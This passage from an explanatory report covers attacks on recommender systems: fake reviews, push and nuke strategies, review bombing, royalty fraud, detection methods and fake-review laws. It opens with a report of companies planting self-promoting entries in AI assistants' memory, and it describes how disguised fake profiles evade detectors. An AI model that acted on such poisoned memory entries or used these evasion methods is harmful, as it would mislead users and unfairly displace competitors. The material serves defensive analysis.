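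The report is good evidence that companies try this, but weaker evidence that it works. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result.

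Every example Microsoft quotes promotes the company behind it. One of its imagined scenarios is titled "Competitor sabotage", but it describes an assistant that keeps suggesting one invoicing service. This harms competitors only through displacement, because they go unmentioned.

### Suppression is mostly untested

None of these 2026 studies tests a nuke attack or a deliberate attempt to degrade a whole system. The evidence for suppression through text comes mainly from Nestaas and colleagues' work on 2024 services. Nazary and colleagues also tested rewritten film descriptions, but got no clear result. Ethical concerns partly explain this gap. Nestaas and colleagues chose not to publish pages portraying real products or companies as dangerous, so their public tests against rivals used invented names or their own lab.

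Results on promotion don't automatically apply to demotion. Sellers can rewrite their own product pages but not a rival's, so to demote a rival they have to use reviews, other websites or claims on their own pages. A famous brand may also be harder to discredit than an invented one, because the model's training data already included information about it. VENOMREC's method could in principle demote items, since reviewers can write about any product and could make a popular item's description more like those of items nobody buys. Testing this would require popular targets, but Guan and colleagues drew theirs from the least popular fifth of the catalogue.

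## Who attacks, and what they stand to gain

Most experiments so far measure what an attacker could do to a recommender. Whether anyone would attack one depends largely on who gains the customers that the attack diverts.

### A simple model of sellers

A simple model suggests that sellers should usually prefer pushing to nuking. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from the research literature.

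Suppose $n$ sellers offer nearly the same product and have equal shares of the customers. For the same money, one of them can run a push that wins 100 sales or a nuke that costs a single rival 100 sales. The seller keeps everything the push wins. After the nuke, the rival's lost customers spread evenly across the other $n-1$ sellers, and the attacker is only one of those:

| Sellers in the market | Attacker's gain from a push | Attacker's gain from a nuke |
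|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | 20 |
| 11 | 100 | 10 |
| 101 | 100 | 1 |

If one of eleven sellers pays for a nuke attack on another, the other nine each gain as much as the attacker. The attacker would have to nuke all ten rivals to gain as much as it would from one attack promoting its own product.

Sellers have even less reason to ruin the platform they sell on, because they lose sales when shoppers leave. Only a competing platform gains.

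A nuked seller's customers often don't scatter evenly among its competitors, as the model assumes they do. If most people who avoid a hotel book the one next door, the neighbour effectively competes in a market of two, however many hotels the city has. Nukes should therefore be most common where the target has one or two close substitutes, while pushes should occur in all kinds of markets.

### Hotels with a close neighbour

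Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, studied fake hotel reviews by comparing two travel sites with different rules, without trying to decide whether any particular review was fake. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but on Expedia a reviewer had to have booked at least one night there through the site in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

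In October 2011, Mayzlin and colleagues collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized American cities. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor and 42 on Expedia. One-star and two-star reviews made up 25% of the total on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. The two sites may attract different people, so the researchers asked whether this gap was wider for hotels that had another hotel within half a kilometre.

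It was wider by 1.9 points. They then separated the neighbours by type, and did the same for five-star reviews and the hotel's own owner:

| Characteristic | Kind of review | Change in the gap between the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Has a neighbour | One or two stars | +3.0 points |
| Has a neighbour outside any chain | One or two stars | a further +1.7 points |
| Has a neighbour whose owner has many hotels | One or two stars | −2.5 points |
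| Is itself outside any chain | Five stars | +2.4 points |
| Has an owner with many hotels | Five stars | −3.1 points |

Out of 120 TripAdvisor reviews, a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner would have about six more bad ones than an isolated hotel. An independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. These figures are differences between types of hotel, so they don't include any faking that all hotels do equally.

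The owner's size probably matters because a scandal over fake reviews for one hotel can hurt all the owner's hotels. When an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland was found to have solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

Mayzlin and colleagues also built a model with two competing firms. Firm A chooses how much effort to spend on praising itself, $e_{AA}$, and on disparaging its rival, $e_{AB}$. The best choices are

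$$e_{AA} = \frac{p_A}{2\,\delta_A\, t}, \qquad e_{AB} = \frac{p_A}{2\,\gamma_A\, t}$$

Here $p_A$ is the firm's price and $t$ measures how strongly customers prefer one firm for reasons other than quality, such as its location. The damage from exposure is $\delta_A$ for false praise and $\gamma_A$ for false criticism. The formulas are otherwise identical, so a firm that risks the same damage either way should push and nuke equally. This matches the first row of the table of sellers, where a nuke is worth as much as a push.

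The evidence for nukes is stronger than the evidence for pushes. TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would produce extra five-star reviews without any cheating. When Mayzlin and colleagues allowed for differences between the ten largest hotel brands, the effect of being independent on five-star reviews was no longer statistically significant, although the effect of the owner's size remained. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason why TripAdvisor's users would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, and the neighbour's effect on bad reviews remained after the same adjustment for brands.

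The study is a limited test of the model. Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotels with and without a close neighbour, so they did not measure how quickly the incentive shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. Results were weaker for reviewers who had posted only once, who might seem the most likely to be fake. Hoteliers can contest suspicious reviews, which may have removed some of the evidence, and a careful faker would avoid new accounts.

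### Restaurants on Yelp

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp. They used the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fake ones. They also examined businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews.

Restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to have suspicious praise, and chains were less likely to. Restaurants that faced more competition received more suspicious criticism. As with the hotels, promotion came from the businesses with the most to gain from a better rating, and nuking depended on which competitors were nearby.

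The result on competition doesn't follow from the simple model, however. A restaurant with one rival has one potential attacker, who would gain all the business it loses, while a restaurant with ten rivals has ten potential attackers, who would each gain a tenth. If effort rises in proportion to the gain, both restaurants should get the same total number of false bad reviews. If people don't bother with small gains, the restaurant with ten rivals should get fewer.

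The rise that Luca and Zervas found has several possible explanations. A larger group of restaurants is more likely to include one reckless owner, who may overestimate the gain or resent a rival. Customers may also switch more easily between similar restaurants on the same street, so that each false review moves more of them. Or, if the software wrongly filters some honest complaints, the rise may partly reflect people complaining differently where they have more choice. The filter's results are informed guesses, and nobody outside Yelp can check them against a list of true fakes.

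### The market for Amazon reviews

The best evidence on promote attacks comes from researchers who observed sellers buying them. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day there were about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each.

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers to buy the product and give it five stars in return for a refund. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer, on average a little over 6 dollars.

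These products were not obviously bad or new. They had an average rating of 4.4 and a median of 45 reviews when the assistants first saw them, and only 94 were less than a month old. Hardly any came from well-known brands.

He and colleagues worked out how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review. If $\lambda$ is the share of the price left after production costs, the number for a product on which Amazon takes an 8% commission is

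$$Q = \frac{1.175 - \lambda}{\lambda - 0.08}$$

The numerator is the cost of the review as a share of the price, including the production cost, sales tax, the payment service's fee and Amazon's commission. The denominator is the profit on an honest sale. The formula leaves out any extra payment to the reviewer and the risk of punishment.

They also explained why sellers would rarely buy bad reviews of a rival's product on Amazon. The attacker has to refund the rival's full price, while the benefit spreads across many other products. The same figures allow a comparison for two products that both sell for 25 dollars, with a rival at the same price. The first three rows follow from their example, and the last three extend it to a nuke in a market of eleven equal sellers:

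| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost, in dollars | 15 | 20 |
| Cost of one five-star review of the seller's own product, in dollars | 19.37 | 24.37 |
| Extra sales needed to recover it | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Cost of one bad review of the rival's product, in dollars | 27.37 | 27.37 |
| Extra sales needed to recover it | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Sales the rival must lose for the attacker to gain that many | 34 | 91 |

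Product A is much easier to promote profitably than B because it is cheaper to make, although both sell for the same price. A nuke attack is hard to justify for either product. The seller of A would have to believe that a single bad review could lose the rival 34 sales, and the attack would first require a purchase from that rival.

Nukes may still occur on Amazon despite that calculation. The assistants searched groups that recruited people to write five-star reviews, so they would not have come across sellers who attacked rivals in other ways.

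### What happened to sales and ratings

After sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, their products received about twice as many reviews a week. The average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 but returned to its earlier level within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. Many sellers also cut prices or bought advertising at the same time, so the fake reviews were not necessarily the cause.

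To isolate the effect of paid reviews, He and colleagues compared products whose sellers happened to be recruiting reviewers around mid-March 2020 with similar products whose campaigns fell at other times. In mid-March, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and without its usual delay, so the reviews that the first group of sellers paid for hardly added to their totals.

Sales were measured by Amazon's sales rank, where a lower number means more sales. The unlucky sellers' rank numbers rose by 22%, so their sales were falling. The other sellers' rank numbers were 31% lower relative to them, for a net improvement of 16% in rank, which is not the same as a 16% increase in sales. This is good evidence that the reviews themselves increased sales, although only 48 products remained in the unlucky group after matching.

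Sales began to fall as soon as recruitment stopped, and average ratings ended up lower than when it began. The share of new reviews with one star rose by about 70%. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new reviews had one star two months after the campaign.

The one-star reviews suggest that most buyers of fake praise had worse products than their ratings implied. The wording of the reviews supports this, since complaints after a campaign were more likely to mention that the product broke or was a waste of money, while earlier ones more often concerned features of the particular product. This matters for an old argument about whether fake praise is just another form of advertising. In theory, sellers of good products could gain most from it, because it could get a new product noticed and the customers it attracts would be satisfied and come back.

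Sellers could still profit because half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, and when Amazon did delete a review, it typically took 53 days.

### From reviews to recommendations

These three studies show who has a reason to cheat and in which direction, but none of them measures personalised recommendations. The nearest evidence is the Amazon products' position in search results, which are also ranked lists. The products moved up sharply when recruitment began and kept most of the improvement for at least two months after it ended, even though their sales and ratings were falling. The effect of a push on ranking can therefore outlast its effect on customers.

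The same act can also affect a product's rating and its recommendations in opposite ways. Every five-star review from the Facebook groups came with a real purchase, so it raised the rating and added to the sales record. A recommender that learns from purchases would count both as signs of interest. If an attacker bought a rival's product to give it one star, the review would lower the rating, but such a recommender would still count the purchase as interest in the product. On a site that requires a purchase before a review, a nuke attack through reviews may therefore slightly promote the product in recommendations.

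A recommender that uses the text of reviews lacks this protection because the criticism is part of its input. The TripAdvisor and Yelp results are more relevant to these systems because both sites let people post reviews without buying anything.

In Mayzlin and colleagues' model, customers know that firms fake reviews and correct for it exactly, so the fakes don't change anyone's choice. Firms post them anyway, because customers would still discount the reviews of a firm that stopped. Software that treats every rating as genuine doesn't correct for fakes, so false reviews might affect a recommender more than they affect a suspicious reader, though the studies don't test this.

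### Attackers who don't want a rival's customers

All of these sellers want more sales. Other attackers want something else, and then the number of competing sellers may not matter at all.

Extortion is the clearest case. In November 2025, Google warned businesses about criminals who post a burst of false one-star reviews and then demand money to stop or remove them, and it gave owners a form for reporting the demands. A competitor who costs a restaurant $1,000 in profit may gain only a small part of that, but an extortionist threatening the same loss can demand up to $1,000, because the restaurant is better off paying.

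Small businesses are especially exposed. If 20 people have given a café an average of 4.8 stars, ten false one-star ratings lower the average to about 3.5. A criminal who threatens to post such ratings doesn't need to know anything about the café's trade or its competitors, and can try the same threat on hundreds of businesses.

Protesters who "review bomb" a product, many of them giving it low ratings at once, usually gain no money. In June 2023, the American novelist Elizabeth Gilbert announced *The Snow Forest*, a novel set in Russia. Hundreds of people gave it one star on the book site Goodreads before anyone could have read it, mostly because they objected to the setting while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Gilbert postponed the book indefinitely.

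As with the complaints about *Spore*, these ratings apparently came from real people with one opinion each. They did not measure the quality of the writing, and a recommender that treated them as if they did would have learned something false.

A second Goodreads case from the same year did involve deception. In December 2023, other writers published evidence that Cait Corrain, whose first novel was due out in 2024, had used several fake accounts to praise that book and give low ratings to other authors' debuts. Corrain admitted it, and the publisher, Del Rey, dropped the novel.

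The pushes make commercial sense, but the nukes don't. A new novel has hundreds of competitors, so ruining one would send almost no readers to any one of the others. Mayzlin and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that two books on the same subject may even help each other's sales, because someone who enjoys one may buy the other. Corrain may have cared less about sales than about standing among that year's debut authors. In a contest for rank, lowering the person just above you moves you up a place, however many others are competing.

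Governments and their supporters may want a critic to go unheard, and a nuke attack can fully achieve this no matter whom the audience turns to instead. In December 2021, Meta, which owns Facebook, said it had removed a network in Vietnam that coordinated false complaints about people who criticised the government, in order to provoke the platform into removing them. The mass blocking and reporting on Twitter in 2023 relied on similar signals.

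Streaming fraud resembles a push attack but doesn't need the recommender. Music services pay royalties based on play counts, so false plays earn money directly. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by using automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

According to the indictment, Smith at one point calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent a play, that would bring in about 3,300 dollars a day. The prosecutors said that he spread the plays over a great many songs so that no single one would attract attention. An ordinary push concentrates false plays on one target so that other people will see it, but royalty fraud can make money without other listeners. A recommender may still learn from the false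 plays in the service's records, but any change in what real listeners hear is a side effect.

The operator of a recommender can also have a motive to manipulate it. Lam and Riedl mention a proposal to keep people's ratings private even from the operator, partly because a company might pay a retailer to rank its products highly. Such a retailer would need no fake accounts, and outsiders would have trouble telling the result from an ordinary recommendation.

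### Fans who coordinate

All the promotion described so far involves false accounts, paid opinions or inside influence. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner consider fans who agree to help an artist. Each fan adds the same new song to one of their existing playlists to get it recommended to people outside the group.

They describe the imbalance that might drive fans to do this. In their data, 10% of artists received 80% of the recommendations, and nearly half of the songs in people's playlists appeared only once. A song that few people have added may get no recommendations, so it has little chance of becoming better known.

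The recommender in their experiments was a public version of one that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers. It looks at the songs in a playlist and suggests what should come next. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained it on playlists from Spotify and changed a small share of them. They measured success as

$$\text{Amp}(\alpha) = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(0)}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of playlists that the fans control, and $S(\alpha)$ is the share of other people's playlists for which the system recommends the song. $S(0)$ is that share without a campaign, which is zero for a new song. A value of 1 means that the song's share of recommendations matches its share of playlists.

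When fans added the song at the same position in every playlist, it had little effect. Two other methods worked better. One puts the song directly before a song that is popular in the group's playlists, so that many fans strengthen the same pattern. The other puts it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. The training data contains few examples of what follows a rare song, so one more can outweigh the rest.

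With as few as 60 playlists, the value reached 25. In a dataset of a million playlists, 60 would be 0.006%, so the system would recommend the song for about 25 times that share of other playlists, which is 0.15%, or 1,500 in a million. An average song in the same number of playlists got one fortieth as many recommendations. The 0.006% share is about an eighth of the smallest one used in *IndirectAD*, although the two experiments measured success differently.

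Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations replaced a song that would have suited the listener. The lost recommendations came from artists of varying popularity, and no single competitor lost unusually many. In the simple model, too, a push benefits one artist and spreads the loss so thinly that nobody has much reason to object.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner distinguish fans' changes to playlists from the attacks in the rest of the literature, which rely on fake profiles that can contain anything. They allow each fan only one change to a playlist, such as adding one song. The playlist belongs to a real person and remains one that person would want to hear.

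An attack is usually defined as one party posing as many. By that definition, the fans are campaigners rather than attackers, and so are the people who gave *The Snow Forest* one star. But the definition also excludes the paid reviewers on Amazon, who were real people with one account each and had bought the product. Their reviews were false because the seller paid for the opinions. A workable definition therefore has to cover paid opinions as well as fake identities.

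The fans pass that test if they like the song, but their campaign isn't entirely candid. They choose the song's position based on how the algorithm learns, so the order of the playlist no longer shows which songs they think go well together. However, nobody promises to arrange a playlist for a recommender's benefit, and shops and artists often ask their customers for support.

The rule of one change doesn't distinguish fans from paid promoters either. A record company could pay 60 strangers to add a song in the same places as the fans did, and their playlists would also meet the rule. The recommender would learn the same thing from both groups. To allow the fans and stop the company, a platform would have to find out why each person added the song, which the playlists don't record.

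## How detection and response depend on the attacker's goal

A platform rarely knows why an account behaves as it does, so its operator has to look for attacks in the ratings, clicks and recommendation lists themselves. What an attack leaves there depends on its goal:

| Goal and method | What stands out | What looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Many high ratings or joint visits for the target | Overall accuracy |
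| Nuke with bad ratings | Many low ratings for the target | Overall accuracy |
| Nuke by displacement | Unusual activity on the items that rise above the target | The target's own record |
| Nuke by provoked penalty | Suspicious praise or orders for the target | Any sign of who is responsible |
| Non-targeted attack | Worse accuracy for many people | Often, each item's average rating |

Lam and Riedl expected the usual accuracy checks to miss pushes and nukes, and called this "unnerving" for recommender operators like themselves. Their attacks barely changed the overall error, but some of the changes were about as large as the improvements that researchers consider significant when comparing algorithms. An operator could therefore measure the change and still mistake it for the effect of an ordinary software update.

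Overall error is more useful for detecting non-targeted attacks than targeted ones, because a non-targeted attack has to raise it to succeed. *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations* tracks the error of a system that retrains every week on the ratings of 10,000 Netflix users. In week 125, the experiment adds 100 fake users who each rate about 10,000 items, or roughly a million ratings in one week. Looking at each week's error separately makes such an attack easier to detect, because one bad week barely moves an average over 125 weeks.

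Displacement, in which an attacker pushes a product off recommendation lists by promoting others, is the hardest attack to trace. The seller can't point to any suspicious ratings because the displaced product has none. The operator would have to find out which items overtook it and check their ratings.

### Features of single profiles

One way to find fake profiles is to measure how they differ from real ones. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, tested this on the small MovieLens dataset. Some of his features came from his own work with Burke, Mobasher and Bhaumik, and others from a 2005 paper by Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir. One feature from the 2005 paper, called RDMA, is the average distance between a user's ratings and everyone else's, with more weight on items that few people have rated:

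$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u} \sum_{i} \frac{|r_{ui} - \bar{r}_i|}{n_i}$$

$N_u$ is the number of items user $u$ has rated, $\bar{r}_i$ is item $i$'s average rating and $n_i$ is how many ratings it has. A false rating of 5 for a film that averages 3 adds 0.25 to the sum if the film has eight ratings, but only 0.0025 if it has 800.

Williams scored each feature by information gain, which measures how much the feature reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. With one fake user for every 20 real ones, the highest possible score is about 0.276, which a feature gets only if it separates the two groups perfectly.

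| Feature | Random push | Random nuke | Average push | Average nuke | Segment push | Love/hate nuke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual number of ratings | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.267 |
| Distance from average ratings (RDMA) | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.239 | 0.249 |
| Gap between suspected target and filler | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.189 | 0.154 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Many profiles with the same suspected target | 0.194 | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.267 |

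The first two features give the same scores for random and average push attacks as for the matching nuke attacks, because most of a fake profile is filler and the filler is the same in both. The attacker's goal matters more for the features used to detect a target. Low ratings are rare on MovieLens, so a group of users who all give one film a 1 and everything else a 5 is conspicuous.

These scores are averages over profiles of many sizes, and the largest profiles rated every film. Williams then trained a classifier on 15 features and tested it on attacks it had not seen. It easily caught random and bandwagon pushes, even those with few filler items, but had more trouble with short profiles in average and segment pushes. Its accuracy on short profiles fell further for random and average nukes than for random and average pushes. It was poor at catching small love/hate attacks but improved as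 they grew. This is a serious gap because a love/hate nuke requires no knowledge of the system, and it was the most effective nuke in one of Williams's tests.

Slight disguises also reduced the share of fake profiles the classifier caught, by more than 37% for short average pushes, more than 30% for average nukes and more than 50% for random nukes. A classifier trained on known attacks may do worse against new ones, and operators have few real examples to train on because, as Cheng and colleagues note, data on fake users is hard to get from working services.

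Williams's classifier also wrongly excluded about 3% of real users. This raised the mean absolute error of the recommender's predictions only from 0.7742 to 0.7772, which was not statistically significant. But in a system with 943 real users and nine fake ones, 3% is about 28 people. Even if the classifier caught all nine fake users, about three-quarters of the accounts it flagged would belong to real people, so an operator could reasonably ignore the flagged accounts' ratings but not ban all the accounts.

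### Monitoring each item's ratings

Another approach is to watch the items. Bhaumik, Williams and their colleagues developed two such methods, and Williams's thesis reports the results. The first compares a film's average rating with those of similar films and raises an alarm if it falls outside a normal range. The other compares a film with its own past. It divides the ratings into three-day intervals and raises an alarm when an interval's average $\bar{x}_t$ is too far from the earlier average $\mu$:

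$$|\bar{x}_t - \mu| > z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the earlier ratings, $n$ is the number of those ratings, and $z$ sets the alarm's sensitivity. An upward change may indicate a push attack on the film, and a downward change a nuke attack.

Monitoring works better when an attack changes the average more. The table uses typical films from Williams's five test groups and calculates the effect of 28 fake users, or 3% of the number of real ones:

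| Type of film | Real ratings | Average | Change after 28 false 5s | Change after 28 false 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few ratings, low average | 31 | 2.61 | +1.13 | −0.76 |
| Few ratings, high average | 32 | 3.50 | +0.70 | −1.17 |
| More ratings, low average | 87 | 2.68 | +0.56 | −0.41 |
| More ratings, high average | 98 | 3.54 | +0.32 | −0.56 |
| Many ratings, high average | 246 | 3.82 | +0.12 | −0.29 |

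At this attack size, the comparison with similar films detected every push in the first three groups. It missed many small pushes in the last two, where false 5s look much like the real ratings. It detected nearly all the nuked films in all five groups. The comparison with a film's own past also had difficulty detecting small pushes on well-liked films but easily detected nukes on them. It gave more false alarms than the comparison with similar films.

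This pattern helps the defender, because sellers have most reason to promote films that are obscure or disliked and to nuke films that people like, and monitoring works best in those cases. But the comparison over time assumed two months of honest ratings before the attack, which a new product doesn't have. An alarm also shows only that ratings have changed, so a burst of real complaints about a faulty product would set it off too.

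### Monitoring an item's hidden factors

An item's average rating doesn't show who is rating it. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, monitor the item's hidden factors instead. When a block of new ratings $y$ arrives from users with factors $X$, the item's factors change by

$$\hat{v} - v = A^{-1}X\left(I + X^{\top}A^{-1}X\right)^{-1}\left(y - X^{\top}v\right)$$

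The last bracket is the difference between the new ratings and the system's predictions. The matrix $A$ summarises the users who rated the item earlier, and $I$ is the identity matrix. As in the earlier example with one hidden factor, existing ratings from similar users make the change smaller.

The method picks a group of users with similar tastes and measures the distance between the group's factors and the item's. If a new block of ratings increases that distance by more than a set amount, the system leaves the whole block out of training. The tests used three sets of film ratings, with fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. The table gives the share of fake blocks that the method caught:

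| Dataset | Average push | Average push, disguised | Random push | Random push, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 people | 100% | 86% | 97% | 65% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 people | 100% | 86% | 100% | 60% |
| Netflix, 10,000 people | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

On the two MovieLens datasets, the method could catch every undisguised push while wrongly rejecting fewer than 10% of genuine blocks. To catch nearly all disguised pushes, it had to reject about 35% of genuine blocks. It failed when fake users numbered less than 1% of real users. Shams and Leith argue that attacks this small have little effect on an item, but pushes in the *IndirectAD* experiments had a small effect even at 0.1%.

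Shams and Leith tested only push attacks. Their method raises an alarm only if the item moves away from the chosen group, so it would miss an attack that moves the item closer. Their results don't show how often a nuke attack would move the item closer.

A 2025 defence for recommenders built on language models, the retrieval-augmented purifier, looks for items in a person's history that rarely appear alongside the others in a separate record of people's behaviour. It removes or replaces those items before the model makes a recommendation. Its tests measure lost accuracy, which is the right measure for a non-targeted attack but doesn't show whether the defence would stop someone from promoting or nuking one item.

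### Limiting what any account can do

An operator can also reduce the damage without identifying the attackers, for example by choosing a more robust algorithm. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) found that common nearest-neighbour methods can be highly vulnerable, while two classes of algorithms they call linear and asymptotically linear are relatively robust.

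In 2007, Resnick and Sami proposed the influence limiter, which can be added to an existing recommender. They compare it to a prediction market, where people gain or lose according to how much they improve a shared forecast. For each person it serves, the system keeps a separate reputation $R_j$ for every rater $j$, and each reputation starts close to zero. Scores run from 0 to 1. If the prediction so far is $\tilde{q}_{j-1}$ and rater $j$'s opinion would change it to $q_j$, the limiter moves it only part of the way:

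$$\tilde{q}_j = (1-\beta_j)\,\tilde{q}_{j-1} + \beta_j\, q_j, \qquad \beta_j = \min(1, R_j)$$

When the person later gives the item a score $u$, the rater's reputation changes according to whether the opinion would have helped:

$$R_j \leftarrow R_j + \beta_j\left[(u - \tilde{q}_{j-1})^2 - (u - q_j)^2\right]$$

Suppose Alice's predicted score for a book is 0.3, and a fake user's rating would raise it to 0.9 if it counted in full. Because the fake user's reputation is 0.01, the prediction rises only to 0.306. Alice then reads the book and scores it 0. The fake user's reputation falls by 0.0072 to 0.0028, while the squared error of the prediction is only about 0.0036 higher than it would have been without the fake user.

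The limiter limits the harm a rater can do, because the rater always loses at least as much reputation as the harm done and a reputation can't fall below zero. If 1,000 fake users each start with a reputation of 0.001, they can add a total squared error of at most 1 to Alice's predictions, over any number of items. The maximum is the same whether they want to raise an item, lower one or ruin all her recommendations.

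The guarantee covers Alice's total error, but an attacker may care about only one item. An error of 1 is enough to get a single prediction completely wrong. Fake users could also build up their reputations by rating other items honestly, then use those reputations to promote or nuke the target item. Alice's total error would stay within the guarantee, but the attack might still work.

The limiter also has to give honest new raters almost no influence until they build a reputation. If a new rater's ratings are good enough to raise their reputation by 10% each time, going from 0.001 to full influence takes 73 ratings. For the same protection against a million fake users instead of a thousand, everyone would have to start at one millionth, and reaching full influence would take 145 ratings, about twice as many.

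According to a summary by IGERT, a US research training programme, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommender that is robust against $n$ fake users must, in the worst case, discard about $\log n$ units of information from each genuine rater.

### Ignoring suspicious data or punishing the seller

Once an operator suspects an attack, it can ignore the suspicious data, punish whoever it thinks is responsible, or both. Ignoring the data removes the gain from a push and the harm from a nuke. The operator doesn't need to know who was responsible, and an honest user whose data is ignored by mistake loses only some influence.

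The weakness of ignoring fake praise is that sellers lose little by trying. Earlier, an example supposed that unnoticed fake orders would bring a shop an extra 2,000 and that a penalty would cost it 10,000. Suppose also that the fakes cost 500 and that the platform catches half of them. The table gives the average result for the shop, depending on who paid for the fakes:

| Platform's response to fakes it catches | The shop paid | A rival paid |
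|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | +500 | +1,000 |
| Ignore them and punish the shop | −4,500 | −4,000 |

If the platform only ignores the fakes, cheating remains profitable for the shop until the platform catches more than 75% of them. A penalty removes the profit, but it also lets the rival cost the shop 4,000 by arranging fakes for it. A platform can avoid this by punishing a shop only when it has evidence of who arranged the fakes, such as the recruitment posts that He and colleagues collected on Facebook.

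A nuke attack that uses bad ratings doesn't raise this problem, because the rated item belongs to the victim. The platform can close the accounts that posted the ratings, but it usually can't tell who controlled them.

### How platforms handle review bombing

Review bombing is difficult for platforms because many of the reviewers are real users. Steam, Valve's game store, has used software since March 2019 to look for unusual bursts of reviews. Valve's staff investigate each alarm. If they decide the reviews are about something unrelated to whether buyers will enjoy the game, they mark the period as off-topic and exclude all its reviews from the game's score. The reviews stay visible, and users can choose to have them counted.

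This response ignores the reviews without punishing the reviewers or the developer, but it also discards honest reviews from the same period. Valve counts complaints about copy protection as off-topic, so a protest like the one against *Spore* would probably not affect a game's score on Steam today, even though some buyers would want to know about it.

Valve treated a burst of praise differently. In April 2019, after the Notre-Dame fire in Paris, Ubisoft gave away *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which recreates the cathedral, and people posted many positive reviews on Steam. Valve decided to count these reviews, partly because the number of people playing had also risen.

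Other sites intervene earlier. Since 2023, Goodreads has been able to temporarily stop accepting ratings for a book when it sees unusual activity. Yelp does the same for businesses that are suddenly in the news. These pauses stop both push and nuke attacks, but they also shut out honest reviewers. In 2019, Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, began basing its main audience score on ratings from people who had bought a ticket, so attackers must buy one for a fake rating to count, whether it is positive or negative.

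### False praise and false criticism in law

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on reviews took effect in October 2024. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. Both cover false criticism as well as false praise:

| Conduct | US rule | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| A business writes a fake review of itself | Banned | Banned |
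| A business writes a fake review of a rival | Banned | Banned |
| A business pays for a review | Banned if the payment depends on a positive or negative opinion | Banned if the review is fake or hides the payment |
| A site hosts other people's fake reviews | Not covered if it only hosts them | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them |

The US rule also bars businesses from using unfounded legal threats to get negative reviews removed, and from claiming that the reviews on their site are complete when they have hidden the bad ones. The clothing company Fashion Nova had already agreed in 2022 to pay $4.2 million over FTC allegations that it blocked reviews with fewer than four stars. A business that believes it is the victim of a nuke attack therefore can't simply delete criticism.

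Enforcement has mostly concerned inflated reputations. In December 2025, the FTC warned ten companies that they might be breaking the new rule. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Before the new law took effect, it got Google to commit to putting warnings on the profiles of businesses that used fake reviews to raise their ratings, and to removing their reviews in repeated cases. Amazon made similar commitments in June 2025.

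These commitments require platforms to punish the business that benefited from fake reviews. This deters sellers from buying praise, but it also increases the harm if someone provokes a platform into punishing the wrong business. The UK law's duty to remove fake reviews doesn't carry that risk, because a platform can meet it by ignoring or deleting the reviews.

Cases about false criticism are rarer than cases about false praise. It is easier to prove that a company benefited from praise of its own product than that it ordered an attack on someone else's. In 2013, Taiwan's competition authority fined Samsung about $340,000 for paying people to praise its phones online and criticise those of its rival HTC.

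Both laws also apply to businesses, so they don't cover fans or protesters with nothing to sell. The US rule barely covers the signals that many recommenders learn from. It bans buying fake followers, views and likes to exaggerate one's influence for commercial gain, but it defines these as measures the public uses to judge influence. Blocks, reports and private browsing records usually don't fit that definition, although a recommender may give them more weight than any review.
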